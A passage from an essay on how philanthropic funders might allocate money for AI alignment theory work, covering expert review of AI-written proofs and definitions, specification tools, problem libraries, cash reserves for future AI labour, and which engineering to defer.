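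The case would weaken if AI began to propose definitions that experts adopted for reasons they could explain. It would also weaken if someone built a tool that quickly turned a proposed definition into testable predictions. Africa thinks new ways of checking claims about alignment would speed up this work more than anything else. Either such definitions or such a tool would be a reason to move money from inventing definitions to judging them.

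Expert review of AI-written theory already deserves some funding, because it is useful whether or not AI gets better at concepts. Mathematicians have a head start: the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help them cope with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The money will support workshops, conferences and standards for reviewing results. Part of Anthropic's $5 million share is computing and access to Claude, according to 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026).

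The same article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes proofs going from scarce to abundant, perhaps faster than people can check and understand them. Justin Solomon, a dean at MIT, gave up on OpenAI's proof about fluid flow within its opening pages. Alignment reviewers could leave checking most proofs to Lean and concentrate on definitions. A funder should measure how well reviewers catch faulty definitions, for instance by planting some among sound ones. If they missed most of the faults, funding more reviews would mainly give people false confidence in the definitions.

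Specification tools could help many programmes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* includes a strand on how people and AI can write and review formal documents together, and two of ARIA's seed grants are for benchmarks in this area. But AI companies and start-ups have good commercial reasons to build tools for specifying software, and ARIA has already cancelled one large award because it expected commercial AI to catch up.

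Philanthropic money would do more for tools with few paying customers. One example is a program that takes two definitions of manipulation and finds a conversation that is manipulation under only one of them. A researcher could then decide which definition classifies it correctly. If a general-purpose model could do this well from a simple prompt, there would be no reason to fund a special tool.

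Libraries of well-posed problems are cheap to fund and directly prepare work for AI. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests that researchers in some fields should spend much of their time writing project proposals for AI to carry out. It also recommends preparing measures of success that are hard to game, because people may have to choose among thousands of AI proposals with little time to study each. This approach is better suited to research that many agents can do at once than to research in which each step depends on the last.

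Existing problem libraries mix problems that are ready for AI with problems that aren't. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether there is a mathematical limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further. Once someone chooses a measure of forgetting, a prover could start work. Another question, whether anyone can define a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal, isn't ready because the definition is what researchers still need to find.

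AI can also write hundreds of problems, as Levine found, so funders shouldn't pay by the problem. They should pay experts to choose a few dozen, state what would count as a solution to each and explain what someone would do differently after seeing it. Funders should judge the problem library by whether solutions change researchers' plans, since even fifty solutions would be a waste of money if no plans changed.

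Reserving money for later AI labour makes sense when the work can wait. If the price of AI research fell tenfold in a year, a million dollars would buy as much next year as ten million today. Even with a 50% chance that outsiders couldn't buy access, waiting would buy five times as much on average. But the money is useless if nobody knows what to ask for or if the results come too late. A large reserve therefore needs a list of good problems and people who can judge the answers.

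*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing into a predictable increase in safety. Theorists have no convincing answer yet, because using more computing for proofs wouldn't fix a bad definition. A modest cash reserve seems enough for now, preferably with written agreements that guarantee access to new models. If companies began to withhold their best models from outsiders, those agreements would become much more valuable than cash.

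Engineering that AI will soon do cheaply should usually be the lowest funding priority. Africa advises against funding routine technical execution, and Anthropic's agents already do much of this work. If a funder pays a team for two years to build software that agents could write in a week next summer, most of the grant is wasted.

Some preparation is an exception because it takes a long time however cheap programming becomes. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* gives the examples of improving physical security, changing an organization's habits and persuading a company to set aside computing power for a safety method. Engineering can also be worth paying for now if it shows early whether a programme will work. ARC's plan to automate its own research is a good candidate, since Christiano thinks it might reveal a fatal problem within a year, before funders have spent much more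 on the plan.
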